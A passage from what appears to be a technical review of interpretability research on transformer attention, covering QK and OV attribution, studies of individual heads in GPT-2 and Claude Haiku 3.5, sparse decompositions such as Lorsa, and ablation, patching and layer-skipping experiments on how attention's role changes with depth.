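| A name comes next (1) | Follows "Aunt" (3) | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| A name comes next (1) | First name (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score for "Sally" is 5.2, and almost all of it comes from one pair. Suppose the text also contains "Tom", which has the first-name feature but doesn't follow "Aunt", so it scores only 0.7. If the head could attend only to these two words, softmax would give "Sally" 0.989 of the weight. Without the feature "follows 'Aunt'", both names would score 0.7 and get half the weight each.

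Kamath and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Claude Haiku 3.5. They scaled down the features for "name of an aunt or uncle" at "Sally", but only in the QK circuits of the heads that carried "Sally" forward. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". With "Aunt Mary Sue" in the prompt, two pairs of features raised one head's attention score for "Sue". "Mary" matched "token after 'Mary'", and the aunt-or-uncle features at the two positions matched each other. A single label for that head would leave out one of these matches.

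OV attribution breaks down what the head writes in the same way. For an output feature with direction w, the contribution of feature q at position j is

Aᵢⱼ · f_q(j) · (wᵀ W_OV v_q)

If a "Sally" feature has an activation of 2 and its pair weight with "say 'Sally'" is 0.9, the head adds 0.989 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.78 to "say 'Sally'".

Sometimes which word a head attends to matters less than whether it attends to that word at all. When Claude Haiku 3.5 had to confirm that a banana is yellow, one group of heads attended from "yellow" to "banana" and wrote features for plausible properties. When the prompt said "red" instead, a different group attended from "red" to "banana" and wrote features for discordant statements. Both groups attend to the same noun, so averaging attention across all heads would hide the difference that leads to "Yes" or "No".

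QK attribution explains the attention score at a position, but the attention weight there also depends on the scores at other positions. A position with a score of 5.2 gets little attention if another scores 9. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but they still have to look for important competitors by hand. The part of the score left unexplained can also be large. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, they found that heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature, but error terms kept them from tracing how that feature arose from the question.

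A researcher who already has a feature in mind can do without an autoencoder. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares how queries and keys vary together when the feature is present and when it is absent. The difference isolates the part of the query and key spaces that carries the feature. The method worked in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, where the parts it found were small and interpretable.

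### The first layer needs no learned features

In GPT-2, the vectors entering the first attention layer are token embeddings plus a learned vector for each position. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, used this to explain first-layer attention without running the model. Multiplying out the score gives six terms:

- one that compares the two tokens
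- one that compares their positions
- two that pair a token with a position
- two that depend only on the attended token or its position

They included layer normalization, which earlier token-by-token tables had left out.

The token term shows which heads help to join split words. If the current token is "iens", heads 4 and 7 rank "sap" (as in "sapiens") highest among earlier tokens, and head 7 ranks "Al" (as in "Aliens") second. For " Jackson", head 7 ranks "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highly. Kamoda and colleagues scored how well each head's token term picks out tokens that combine with the current one. The average AUROC ranged from 0.88 for head 7 to 0.29 for head 5, so even within the first layer, only some heads do this.

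The position terms give higher scores to nearby tokens, regardless of the words. Together with the token term, they help explain why early heads often attend to the other pieces of a word. Kamoda and colleagues also trace high scores for the first token to layer normalization. In Llama models, the massive activations behind sinks can form only after an attention step, but a model with a learned vector for every position can give the first token a high score in the first layer. The finding that the first layer has no sinks may therefore not hold for models like GPT-2.

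In later layers, the same calculation would need features in place of tokens. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to turn feature pairs into simple rules for every head in GPT-2 Small. One first-layer rule is that a feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier. They tested the rules by predicting whether each of 100 features per head would be active on held-out text. The rules fitted early heads well, but higher layers generally had lower scores and needed more rules.

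Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the decline may come from the autoencoders rather than the heads. There is also reason to expect a decline, because first-layer rules refer to tokens while rules in later layers refer to features that have their own rules, so a full description in words grows longer with depth.

Early heads can still behave in ways that a list of examples would not show. Some features have a distractor, a word that draws the head's attention away and suppresses the feature. For instance, in a text with "Canadian city … speaks", a head may promote "English" unless the city is Montreal. Friedman and colleagues found distractors in the first layer, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for how many features have them, over a quarter in one place and over a third in another.

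### Early and middle heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Most studies of single heads use small models or a narrow task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 across a broad range of text. Its tool shows where a head attends in many examples, groups the head's queries, keys and outputs, and calculates QK and OV attributions using a list of 10 million features.

They found induction heads throughout the model. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in middle layers matched more loosely. One middle-layer head responded to rhyme. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not occurred before. The top feature pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied the line break as a literal induction head would, so only the rule for where to attend was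 looser.

Other heads matched words across languages, antonyms, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". An induction score is based on earlier copies of the same token, so it misses all of these. If induction in the middle layers simply stops depending on exact repetition, a chart of that score by depth could make induction appear to fade there.

Even literal induction varies more than a single score can show. Kissane and colleagues compared two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. When a single token repeated, head 5.5 scored about 0.7 and head 5.1 scored below 0.3, but head 5.1 scored above 0.7 when at least two tokens in a row matched. A test with one fixed prefix length would therefore rate these two heads very differently.

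An early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to an earlier one. On broader text, it also joins the two pieces of years such as 1776 (split into "1" and "776") and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability". Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most, to the head's queries, keys and outputs. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in each, and together they accounted for most of the examples the researchers saw.

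The researchers knew the head's behaviours but still didn't have an exact rule. The feature pairs suggested that the head would join the pieces of any year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

A middle-layer head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions was much harder to describe. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions, its attention patterns gave only a vague idea of its function, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. Across feature pairs, the head attended to content that the model had marked as relevant, such as a correct answer, a sentiment or the current speaker. Features at the position it attended from indicated that the model was about to repeat such content.

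Different examples involved entirely different features, so the head could have several similar behaviours. But Luger and colleagues think it probably has one general function, because the key matrix mapped many of the "relevant content" features close together even though they pointed in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test.

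Another middle-layer head attended mostly between places, people and teams. Tests on custom sentences suggested that it attends to the item that doesn't belong. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. The researchers then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended most from the country's name to the foreign city.

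The head's weights support this account. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities had an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the query and key matrices were applied, the similarity was −0.47, while for cities in other countries it was close to zero. The head therefore lowers attention to a country's own cities more than it raises attention to foreign ones. On ordinary text the pattern was far less clear, and many examples didn't involve an odd one out, so Luger and colleagues think this account describes only part of what the head does.

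### Why a head attended from "Ivory" to "a"

In one text, this head put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on "a" (in "we've had a real laugh"). The two words themselves don't explain this, but the text described a trip to Zambia, and QK attribution showed that the strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a".

Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. It was 0.10 with Lusaka, the Zambian capital, and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. These results fit the idea that the head avoids matching items, but a mismatch alone doesn't explain the original 0.87, since at least half of the other countries gave 0.27 or less.

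To find out how a Zambian feature had reached a word as ordinary as "a", the researchers searched for earlier heads that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit and the only earlier word connected with Zambia. They found one whose OV circuit wrote the same Zambian features that the later head read. This is token mixing again, but here it affects where the later head attends as well as what it copies. The researchers inferred the earlier head's role from what it writes, and switching that head off would test the link more directly.

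A plot of the later head's attention accurately shows which position it attends to, but not why. Attention rollout wouldn't explain why either, because it takes the later head's attention as given.

Earlier layers can also change the position a head attends from. GPT-2 Small can complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave some milk to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers showed that some heads detect the repeated name and later heads move this information to the end of the sentence, so that the heads that copy a name attend less to "John". *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks the model's weights into small components and finds the same link, with the output of head 8.6 suppressing certain names in the attention of head 9.6. It finds no component specific to "Mary", so its account of what gets copied is less complete.

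Kissane and colleagues used attention features to find what the heads record about the repeated name. Three features in layer 5 depended on whether the name had first appeared before or after "and". To check this, the researchers replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. When those prompts had new names and extra filler but kept the name's place relative to "and", 93% of the model's preference for the right name remained, measured against removing the outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained. A plot of the late head's attention would highlight "Mary" but would not show that "and" had helped determine where the head attended.

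### Replacing heads with smaller units

If one head does several things, better units might be smaller than a head, or might combine parts of several heads. Three methods learn such units from a model's attention layers:

| Method | What it learns | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output sparse autoencoder | Features in the combined output of a layer's heads | Why the heads attended where they did |
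| Multi-token transcoder | Features at the attended position, the mix of heads that moves them, and their effect where they arrive | How the original heads' attention patterns formed |
| Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) | Thousands of small heads, each writing in one direction | QK circuits that are still complex and that groups of small heads share |

Kissane and colleagues trained an attention-output autoencoder for every layer of GPT-2 Small and judged 30 features from each. They also described what the heads in different layers mostly write. Averaged over their bands of layers, numbered from 0, the results were:

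| Layers | Features they could interpret | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 90% | Single tokens, word pairs and syntax |
| 4–9 | 77% | More complex grammar and concepts, such as reasoning or time |
| 10–11 | 72% | Some complex concepts, but mainly grammatical adjustments and word-pair completions in the last layer |

With 30 features per layer, the figure for a single layer could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The change in content matters more here. Someone looking only at this model's final layer would see mostly grammatical finishing work and miss the more abstract features in the middle layers.

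Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Each feature has a fixed mix of heads, so one can see both where information came from and where it went, which an attention-output autoencoder doesn't show. One feature attended to surprising inputs, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. The researchers asked readers to treat these results as preliminary.

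To test whether different layers move similar information, they also trained autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 separately, then one on both layers together. The joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features for the same accuracy, which they consider significant evidence that attention features extend across layers. They chose these layers because both contained clear induction heads, so other pairs might have less in common. The residual stream also carries information from layer 4 to layer 10, so similar value vectors don't prove that the heads in both layers use that information for the same purpose.

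*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lorsa and trained it on every layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa replaced the 12 heads in each layer with about 6,000 small ones, of which 64 are active at each token. The small heads included induction heads for particular words and heads for abbreviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, some attended to a topic, such as the presidency, from every later token in the sentence.

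In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues used a language model to describe the small heads and scored how well the descriptions matched the heads' behaviour. The scores fell in deeper layers, as did those for attention-output features. This may be because deeper units do more unrelated things, or because the scoring method handles long-range connections badly. Friedman and colleagues' rules also became less accurate with depth, so the trend is fairly well supported in small models. None of these studies can separate the effect of deep heads' complexity from the effect of the tools' shortcomings.

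Lorsa also handles each layer separately. He et al. tried to find small heads that depend on the output of earlier ones, as in the "Ivory" example, but their early attempts failed.

### Functions spread over several heads, and heads with no full description

The *HeadVis* results cover only a few heads, and Luger and colleagues picked the line-width head because its behaviours separated so cleanly. All the heads they studied closely are in early or middle layers. The study gives good examples of how attention becomes harder to read with depth, but it can't show how common hard-to-read heads are, or what final-layer heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 do.

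Luger and colleagues suspect that some functions are spread over several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real large language model. Other studies seem to have found such functions. Jermyn and colleagues found that transcoders limited to one head per feature usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. He and colleagues report that about 25% of Lorsa's small heads draw on more than one original head. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer model into simple pieces and found that the pieces in attention layers typically span several heads. Two of them together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is".

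Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an example. Luger and colleagues want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when one looks at several together. One of Lorsa's units, an induction head for "you", draws almost equally on two heads in Pythia-160M, but both are recognisable induction heads on their own, so it wouldn't qualify. The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found may come closer, though their model has only 67 million parameters. If functions that are clear only across several heads are common in large models, comparing layers head by head could miss a function that both layers perform.

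Better units may not be simple either. A neuron in a feed-forward network writes in one direction, but an attention head compares queries and keys along many directions and can write in many. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from features that each compare just one direction, but couldn't match the originals well with a reasonable number of features. Lorsa likewise performed worse when He and colleagues reduced the size of its QK circuits. Luger and colleagues think the answer-selection head may be a single function that needs many directions. They can give examples of what it does, but neither they nor anyone they cite has fully described a head of this kind.

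## Testing by intervention which layers' attention matters

Researchers test whether a head affects the model's answer by changing something inside the model and measuring how the answer changes. The interpretation of the result depends on the depth of the change, because a change in an early layer can affect every later layer, while a change in the last layer can affect almost no further computation.

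### Direct and total effect

Suppose an early head adds one unit to the residual stream along a direction u. A later head reads the amount along u and adds twice that amount along another direction, v. The score for the answer equals the amount along v, so it is 2 when both heads are working.

The early head writes nothing along v, so its direct effect on the score is 0. But without it, the later head has nothing to copy and the score falls from 2 to 0, so the early head's total effect is 2. The later head's direct and total effects are both 2.

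A method that measures only direct effects would therefore attribute the whole score to the later head. Total effects aren't shares of the score either. Here they add up to 4, although the score is only 2, because removing either head removes the same two units.

Even a head in the last attention layer usually has some indirect effect, because a feed-forward network then processes its output. Pythia models are an exception, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) mention in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. These models run the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer in parallel, so only the final rescaling and the output matrix follow their last heads.

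### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

The logit lens turns the residual stream at a middle layer into a prediction, as if the model ended there. For the vector h after layer ℓ, it calculates

softmax(W_U · LN(h))

where LN is the model's final layer normalization and W_U its output matrix. As Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, explain, this amounts to assuming that all the remaining layers contribute nothing. In the example with u and v, the logit lens would show a score of 0 after the early head and 2 after the later one, as if the early head had done nothing.

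The logit lens shows the depth at which the answer can already be decoded with the model's output matrix. Curth and colleagues wanted to find that depth, so they preferred it to the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer to compensate for the layers that follow.

Direct logit attribution measures a single component's direct effect by applying the output matrix to what that component wrote. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) used it on a model instructed to lie on true-or-false questions. The paper reports that attention layers below 40 contributed almost nothing directly to the difference between "True" and "False", layers 40 to 45 contributed a little, and layers 45 to 75 contributed most of it. The researchers think layers 45 to 75 mostly write out the response, and that the model processes the instruction to lie before layer 40. Direct attribution is compatible with that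 view but can't confirm it.

The method can also give an early head too much credit. Suppose the head writes 3 units along v and a later component erases whatever lies along v. Direct attribution gives the head a score of 3 and the later component −3, but removing the head changes nothing, because the later component would have erased its output anyway. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates this kind of erasure and the resulting misleading scores in a four-layer transformer.

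### Ablating and patching a single head

To ablate a head, researchers take these steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record how far the score of the right answer exceeds that of a wrong one.
2. Run it again, but replace the head's output with zeros, with its average over many texts, or with its output on an unrelated text.
3. Let all later layers recalculate from the changed residual stream.
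4. Compare the two results. The difference is the head's total effect.

Holding the later layers at their original values in the third step would give the direct effect instead.

Activation patching uses two prompts of equal length that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of Italy is" and "The capital of France is". The first is the clean prompt and the second the corrupted one. Researchers run the corrupted prompt with one head's output taken from the clean run, then calculate how much of the original behaviour returns:

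(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If "Rome" leads "Paris" by 4 in the clean run, trails it by 2 in the corrupted run and leads by 1 after the patch, then patching the head restored (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the difference.

Putting a clean value into a corrupted run is called denoising, and the reverse is called noising. The two can give opposite results for the same heads:

| How the answer depends on two heads | Noising one head | Denoising one head |
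|---|---|---|
| It needs both | Breaks the answer | Restores nothing |
| Either is enough | Changes nothing | Restores the answer |

A study that patches in only one direction can miss important heads. Patching also misses any head that does the same thing on both prompts, even if the model couldn't answer either prompt without it.

### Two steps of one question

A question that takes two steps to answer should show whether attention does different work at different depths. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, looked for such differences in GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads in 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35. One of their prompts asks for the head of state of the country of which Fernando Santos is a citizen. The model has to get from Santos to Portugal, and then from Portugal to its president. The corrupted version of the prompt names Lionel Messi instead, which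 changes both the country and the president.

They restored one head's clean output at a time and averaged the scores over 100 cases. They did this once with a question about the intermediate fact alone (the country, in this example) and once with the full question. Only 54 heads recovered at least 1% of the difference on either one:

| Type of head | Number | Median layer |
|---|---|---|
| More than twice the effect on the intermediate fact | 14 | 23 |
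| More than twice the effect on the final answer | 9 | 31 |
| In between | 31 | not reported |

When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels of the first two groups, the medians differed by eight layers or more 1.6% of the time (p = 0.016). Heads that mainly serve the final answer seem to lie later, but most of the 54 heads serve both steps. The comparison also uses only 23 heads, many of which may have very small effects.

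The scores for the intermediate fact come from a separate, one-step question. They show that a head helps the model name Portugal when the prompt asks for it. It is reasonable to assume, but not shown, that the head also helps when Portugal is only an intermediate step towards naming the president.

At least half of the heads that mainly serve the final answer lie in layer 31 or below. A plot of layer 35 would miss all of these and most or all of the heads that serve the first step.

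Zhao and colleagues also used a gradient-based map of the model to decide which weights to change when teaching it a new fact. In a test on 1,000 cases, changing only the mapped parts gave 67.7% accuracy on multi-step questions, compared with 26.0% for changing only the feed-forward networks and 15.1% for changing a random selection the same size as the map. The map evidently captures something the model uses, and changing the feed-forward networks alone isn't enough. The test provides no evidence about the eight-layer gap between the two groups of heads.

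### The decision to cite a source

In retrieval-augmented generation, a model receives documents with a question and often has to cite them. The heatmaps in *C2-Cite* showed citations only through the last layer's attention. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) patched components throughout Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find which ones determine whether it cites.

For example, they asked the model for the capital of Uganda and told it to cite the document only if it was relevant. The document gave the answer in one run and was an unrelated sentence of the same form in the other. They then compared the score of an opening bracket, which would begin a citation, with that of a full stop.

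The decision depended on components from the bottom of the model to well above the middle. The feed-forward network in layer 0 mattered at the word "Uganda" in the document. The vector at "Uganda" in the question also mattered. The question was the same in both runs, so this vector evidently recorded that the document had mentioned the same country. Many heads and feed-forward networks in layers 10 to 20 contributed moderately. At the end of the answer, later components, including a head in layer 24, raised the score of the bracket relative to the full stop.

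Corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10–30%. This is consistent with a decision that requires several conditions to hold at once. It also means the head in layer 15 isn't a "citation head", although the corruption result alone would suggest that it is.

The researchers then scaled the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs of components that favoured citing by 1.2 produced more than 90% of the citations the model had left out, and multiplying those of the necessary components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On harder questions with several documents, scaling raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, so the components matter there too, but scaling them corrects few of the answers.

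Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between document and question, and that its citations may not reflect where its answer came from. Their comparison can't fully separate name matching from real support for the answer, because the relevant documents named the country in the question and the unrelated ones apparently didn't. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test. Patching also identified which components matter, but not which of them pass information to which others.

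### Disturbing earlier tokens from one layer upwards

Researchers can also ask from which layer upwards a model could do without attention to earlier words. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tested this in four models. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, which have 32 layers each, answered questions and wrote summaries, and Llemma-7B, a model for mathematics, did arithmetic. Without retraining the models, the researchers made four kinds of change at a chosen layer k:

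- **Noise:** they replaced the vectors of all earlier tokens with random ones of the same length, or shuffled the numbers within each vector, and let the higher layers continue from there.
- **Freezing:** they stopped updating the earlier tokens, so all higher layers read the vectors from layer k.
- **Swapping:** they replaced the vector of one word with that of another word from a different prompt.
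- **Skipping:** they left out the attention part of every layer from k upwards.

Noise tests whether the current position still needs information from earlier ones. Freezing the earlier positions still lets the higher layers attend to them, so it tests only whether those positions need more processing.

The simplest task was to name the capitals of 194 countries. In all three models, freezing the top half of the layers or adding noise in the top 30% barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy usually stayed near chance when a change began below a certain layer and rose sharply when it began higher. That layer ranged from 8, for freezing in Llama2, to 25, for shuffled vectors in Yi.

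Swapping gave the clearest result. When the researchers replaced "Italy" with "France" in the lower layers, the model answered "Paris". The same swap in roughly the top third of layers had no effect, and the model still answered "Rome". So if a plot of the final layer shows attention to "Italy" on such a question, that attention is unlikely to be how the model identifies the country.

The other tasks don't fit this picture nearly as well. The table shows from where upwards each change had little or no cost:

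| Task and model | Freezing | Noise | Skipping attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, three models | About layer 15 | Layers 20–25 | Layers 20–25 |
| Arithmetic, Llemma | Layer 16 | Top 10% | Never |
| SQuAD, Llama2 | Layers 18–20 | Layers 25–27 | Layer 27 |
| SQuAD, Yi | Layer 25 | Never fully | Never fully |
| SQuAD, Mistral | Layer 30 | Never fully | Never fully |

SQuAD tests whether a model can find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Mistral-7B's performance on it held up only when freezing began at layer 30 or later, although the key-value test described earlier placed the model's retrieval in layers 15 to 20. The model evidently still uses the text after finding the relevant passage in the middle layers.

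When the models summarized 100 news articles, freezing from layer 20 did not lower Llama2's scores and lowered Mistral's slightly, but noise clearly lowered both. The paper is inconsistent about Yi. According to the text, Yi matched its normal performance under every change that began late enough, but a figure caption states that no model withstood any change except freezing. Late attention plausibly matters more for summaries than for naming a capital, because a summary repeatedly needs new material from the article.

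The arithmetic problems had two or three single-digit numbers, such as "1+2+3=". Freezing from layer 16 did no harm, but noise did, even in layers near the top. Late layers therefore seem to read the numbers, or something calculated from them, in a form already available halfway up the model.

Skipping attention reduced arithmetic performance to chance, no matter which layer the skipping started at. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model has to use attention all the way through because every token in these problems is critical. That explanation doesn't fit their noise results. If the model can still answer when noise replaces all earlier tokens in the top 10% of its layers, it can't depend on reading those tokens there.

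One possible explanation is that late heads attend partly to their own position, as they often do in the three-phase account of attention. Noise leaves that position unchanged, but skipping attention removes its contribution too. Another possible explanation is that skipping attention gives the feed-forward networks inputs unlike any in their training. An experiment that let each position attend only to itself would help decide between the two.

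### What whole layers do

Lad and colleagues removed whole layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in several GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and swapping two middle layers did less damage than removing one. Removing the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia, but GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same.

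From these tests and others, they proposed four stages of inference:

| Stage | What the layers may do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Great sensitivity to removal, and much attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up information from the context | Classifiers find more in the vectors, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the answer |
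| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common after about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what would add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens are most common in the final layers |

If this is right, a plot of the final layer mainly shows attention while the model is refining a prediction it has largely made. Lad and colleagues present the stages as a hypothesis and stress that the boundaries are fuzzy, that several stages can overlap, and that averages over many tokens may hide what happens to any particular kind of token.

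The finding that attention to the previous five tokens falls with depth is weak evidence that heads in higher layers have less preference for nearby words, because an attention sink could produce the same decline. Suppose a head in a lower layer puts 50% of its weight on the last five tokens, and a similar head in a higher layer puts 80% on the first token and half of the remainder on the last five. Their share drops from 50% to 10%, although the preference for nearby words hasn't changed.

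Researchers at Google DeepMind had already tested whether early layers process mainly local context in a way that avoids this problem. They cut long texts down to the last few tokens and compared the last token's vector with its vector in the full text, after subtracting the average vector. With five tokens of context, the two vectors were much more similar in early layers than in later ones, with similarity declining over roughly the first ten layers and then levelling off. When only the last token remained, the similarity was much lower even after the first layer, which shows that early layers use neighbouring words.

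The specialisation was only partial. Even with ten tokens of context, the vectors usually didn't match closely, so some information from further back also reaches the early layers, especially at punctuation marks and common words. The curves for five and ten tokens also fell in the same layers. The test therefore supports the claim that early layers generally favour nearby text, but not that each layer handles a particular distance.

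### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and measured how much this changed the model's prediction and the output of later layers. They also skipped each layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the changes after that position, which can only come through attention.

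Layers in the second half of the model mattered as much as earlier ones for the current prediction. But skipping them at earlier positions barely affected later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Attention's contribution to the residual stream also dropped sharply around the middle of the model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and doesn't compute results for later tokens to use.

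This agrees with the freezing experiments on capitals and arithmetic. If little of what the upper layers add to earlier positions is needed later, a model can stop updating those positions halfway through its layers. Attention in the upper half may still matter, because it can read the information that the lower half stored at those positions.

The evidence conflicts on whether earlier tokens still matter in late layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, Csordás and colleagues replaced the vector of one token at a time with an average vector. In their arithmetic example, the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly at all after that. In Llemma, noise in all earlier tokens at once reduced accuracy in all but the top 10% of layers. The two experiments used different interventions as well as different models. Changing all earlier tokens at once removes any spare copies of the information,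 and random vectors may themselves do harm.

They also tested whether harder problems use more layers. If eₗ is the effect of layer l on later positions, their depth score is the average layer number weighted by these effects:

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ

With effects of 3, 2 and 1 in layers 1 to 3, the depth score is 10/6, or about 1.7. If the effects were 1, 2 and 3, it would be about 2.3. The score didn't rise when maths problems were harder or when questions had more steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same underuse of depth in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, across training methods and task demands.

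Curth and colleagues suspected that such measures were too coarse, because they average over many tokens and define difficulty loosely. They instead used short stories about family relations. A two-step story might say that Michael has a son called John and John has a sister named Elizabeth, then end with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The next word has to be "daughter", so the model must do the whole calculation before that one token. Adding more relatives makes the task harder in a controlled way.

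Family words became readable with the logit lens about two-thirds of the way through every model. In several of the largest models, the right answer started to appear several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Smaller models showed little difference.

They also replaced one relation in a story and patched its vector back, layer by layer. In longer stories, information about the relation generally began to move to other positions in earlier layers. In some tests it also reached the final position in earlier layers, but not when the stories contained a wider variety of relations.

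These findings only partly contradict Csordás and colleagues. An average over all layers and positions can stay the same while a particular piece of information moves at a different depth. This may also explain why Zhao and colleagues found separate heads for two steps of a question. Curth and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for adaptive depth in ordinary pretrained models is still limited. The evidence was clearer after they trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. It was clearest when they changed all the weights, but those models then lost their general ability to produce language.

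The final layers also sometimes made the readable answer worse. Phi-4-Reasoning had the right answer to up to 50% of ten-step stories at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last one, where its top choice was often a blank line of underscores. Curth and colleagues think the unfamiliar prompt format partly caused this. In such a case, an explanation based on the final layer would describe how the model formats its output but omit that it had worked out the relation.

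Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which supports comparing models by relative depth. But this experiment compared whole layers, and a particular head may still be at a different relative depth in each model, as Trott's results for previous-token heads show.

### When later heads compensate

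Removing a head can have a small effect because the head does little or because other components make up for its absence. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures this compensation by comparing a head's direct effect on the right answer's score with how much the score falls when the head is removed. If a head directly contributes 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2 without it, later components have made up about 0.3. If the score falls by 0.8, later components have got worse, which the paper calls downstream breakage.

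*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this kind of compensation between whole attention layers. When the researchers removed one layer, another increased its effect. They ask which layer is responsible for the answer, the one that normally produces it or the one that can replace it.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) suggests that some apparent repair isn't repair, because some heads already counteract others in the undisturbed model. Suppose head A adds 3 to the score, and head B reads A's output and subtracts 1. When A is removed, B stops subtracting, so the score falls by 2 instead of 3, as if another head had made up the difference.

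Removing the heads separately and together can tell a counterweight from a genuine backup, which steps in only when A is missing:

| Second head | Both heads working | Without A | Without the second head | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Counterweight | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In both rows, A has a direct effect of 3 and removing it lowers the score by 2, so only the other two tests distinguish them. Real heads won't give such clean results, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* bases its conclusion about heads on only seven heads, all of which turned out to be counterweights in the task of completing sentences like the one about John and Mary.

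Later parts of a model can compensate for a removed head, which makes scores from different depths hard to compare. A head in layer 5 of a 32-layer model may seem unimportant because the 27 layers above it adjusted to its removal. For a head in the last layer, only a feed-forward network and the final rescaling can compensate. The rescaling alone can hide part of a loss, because removing a component may shorten the vector, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains.

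### Replacement values the model never meets

The choice of replacement changes what an ablation tests. Suppose a head's output along some direction always lies between 8 and 12. Replacing it with the average, 10, removes the information in its variation but keeps the constant part. Replacing it with 0 also removes the constant part and gives later layers a value they have never received. If the model then fails, the cause may be the missing constant rather than the lost variation.

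*Every Ablation Is a Dose* treats replacing activations with zeros or with averages as doses of different sizes, and compares the replacements with the range of values the model normally produces. A replacement outside that range can exaggerate a layer's importance. Lad and colleagues replaced the outputs of whole layers with zeros, so the catastrophic result for the first layer may partly reflect how abnormal the second layer's input became. They make a similar point and regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding.

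Replacing a head's output with one from another real text avoids values the head could never produce, but it brings in information from that text and may conflict with the rest of the prompt. Curth and colleagues found that the direction of a patch also mattered in GPT-2 Large models trained on the family stories. Restoring "brother" in a story that now said "uncle" worked much less well than the reverse. The models attended more to "uncle", so information about it had spread to later positions before the patch. A low score in one direction therefore didn't mean that the layer was unimportant.

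### Results that hold for one task only

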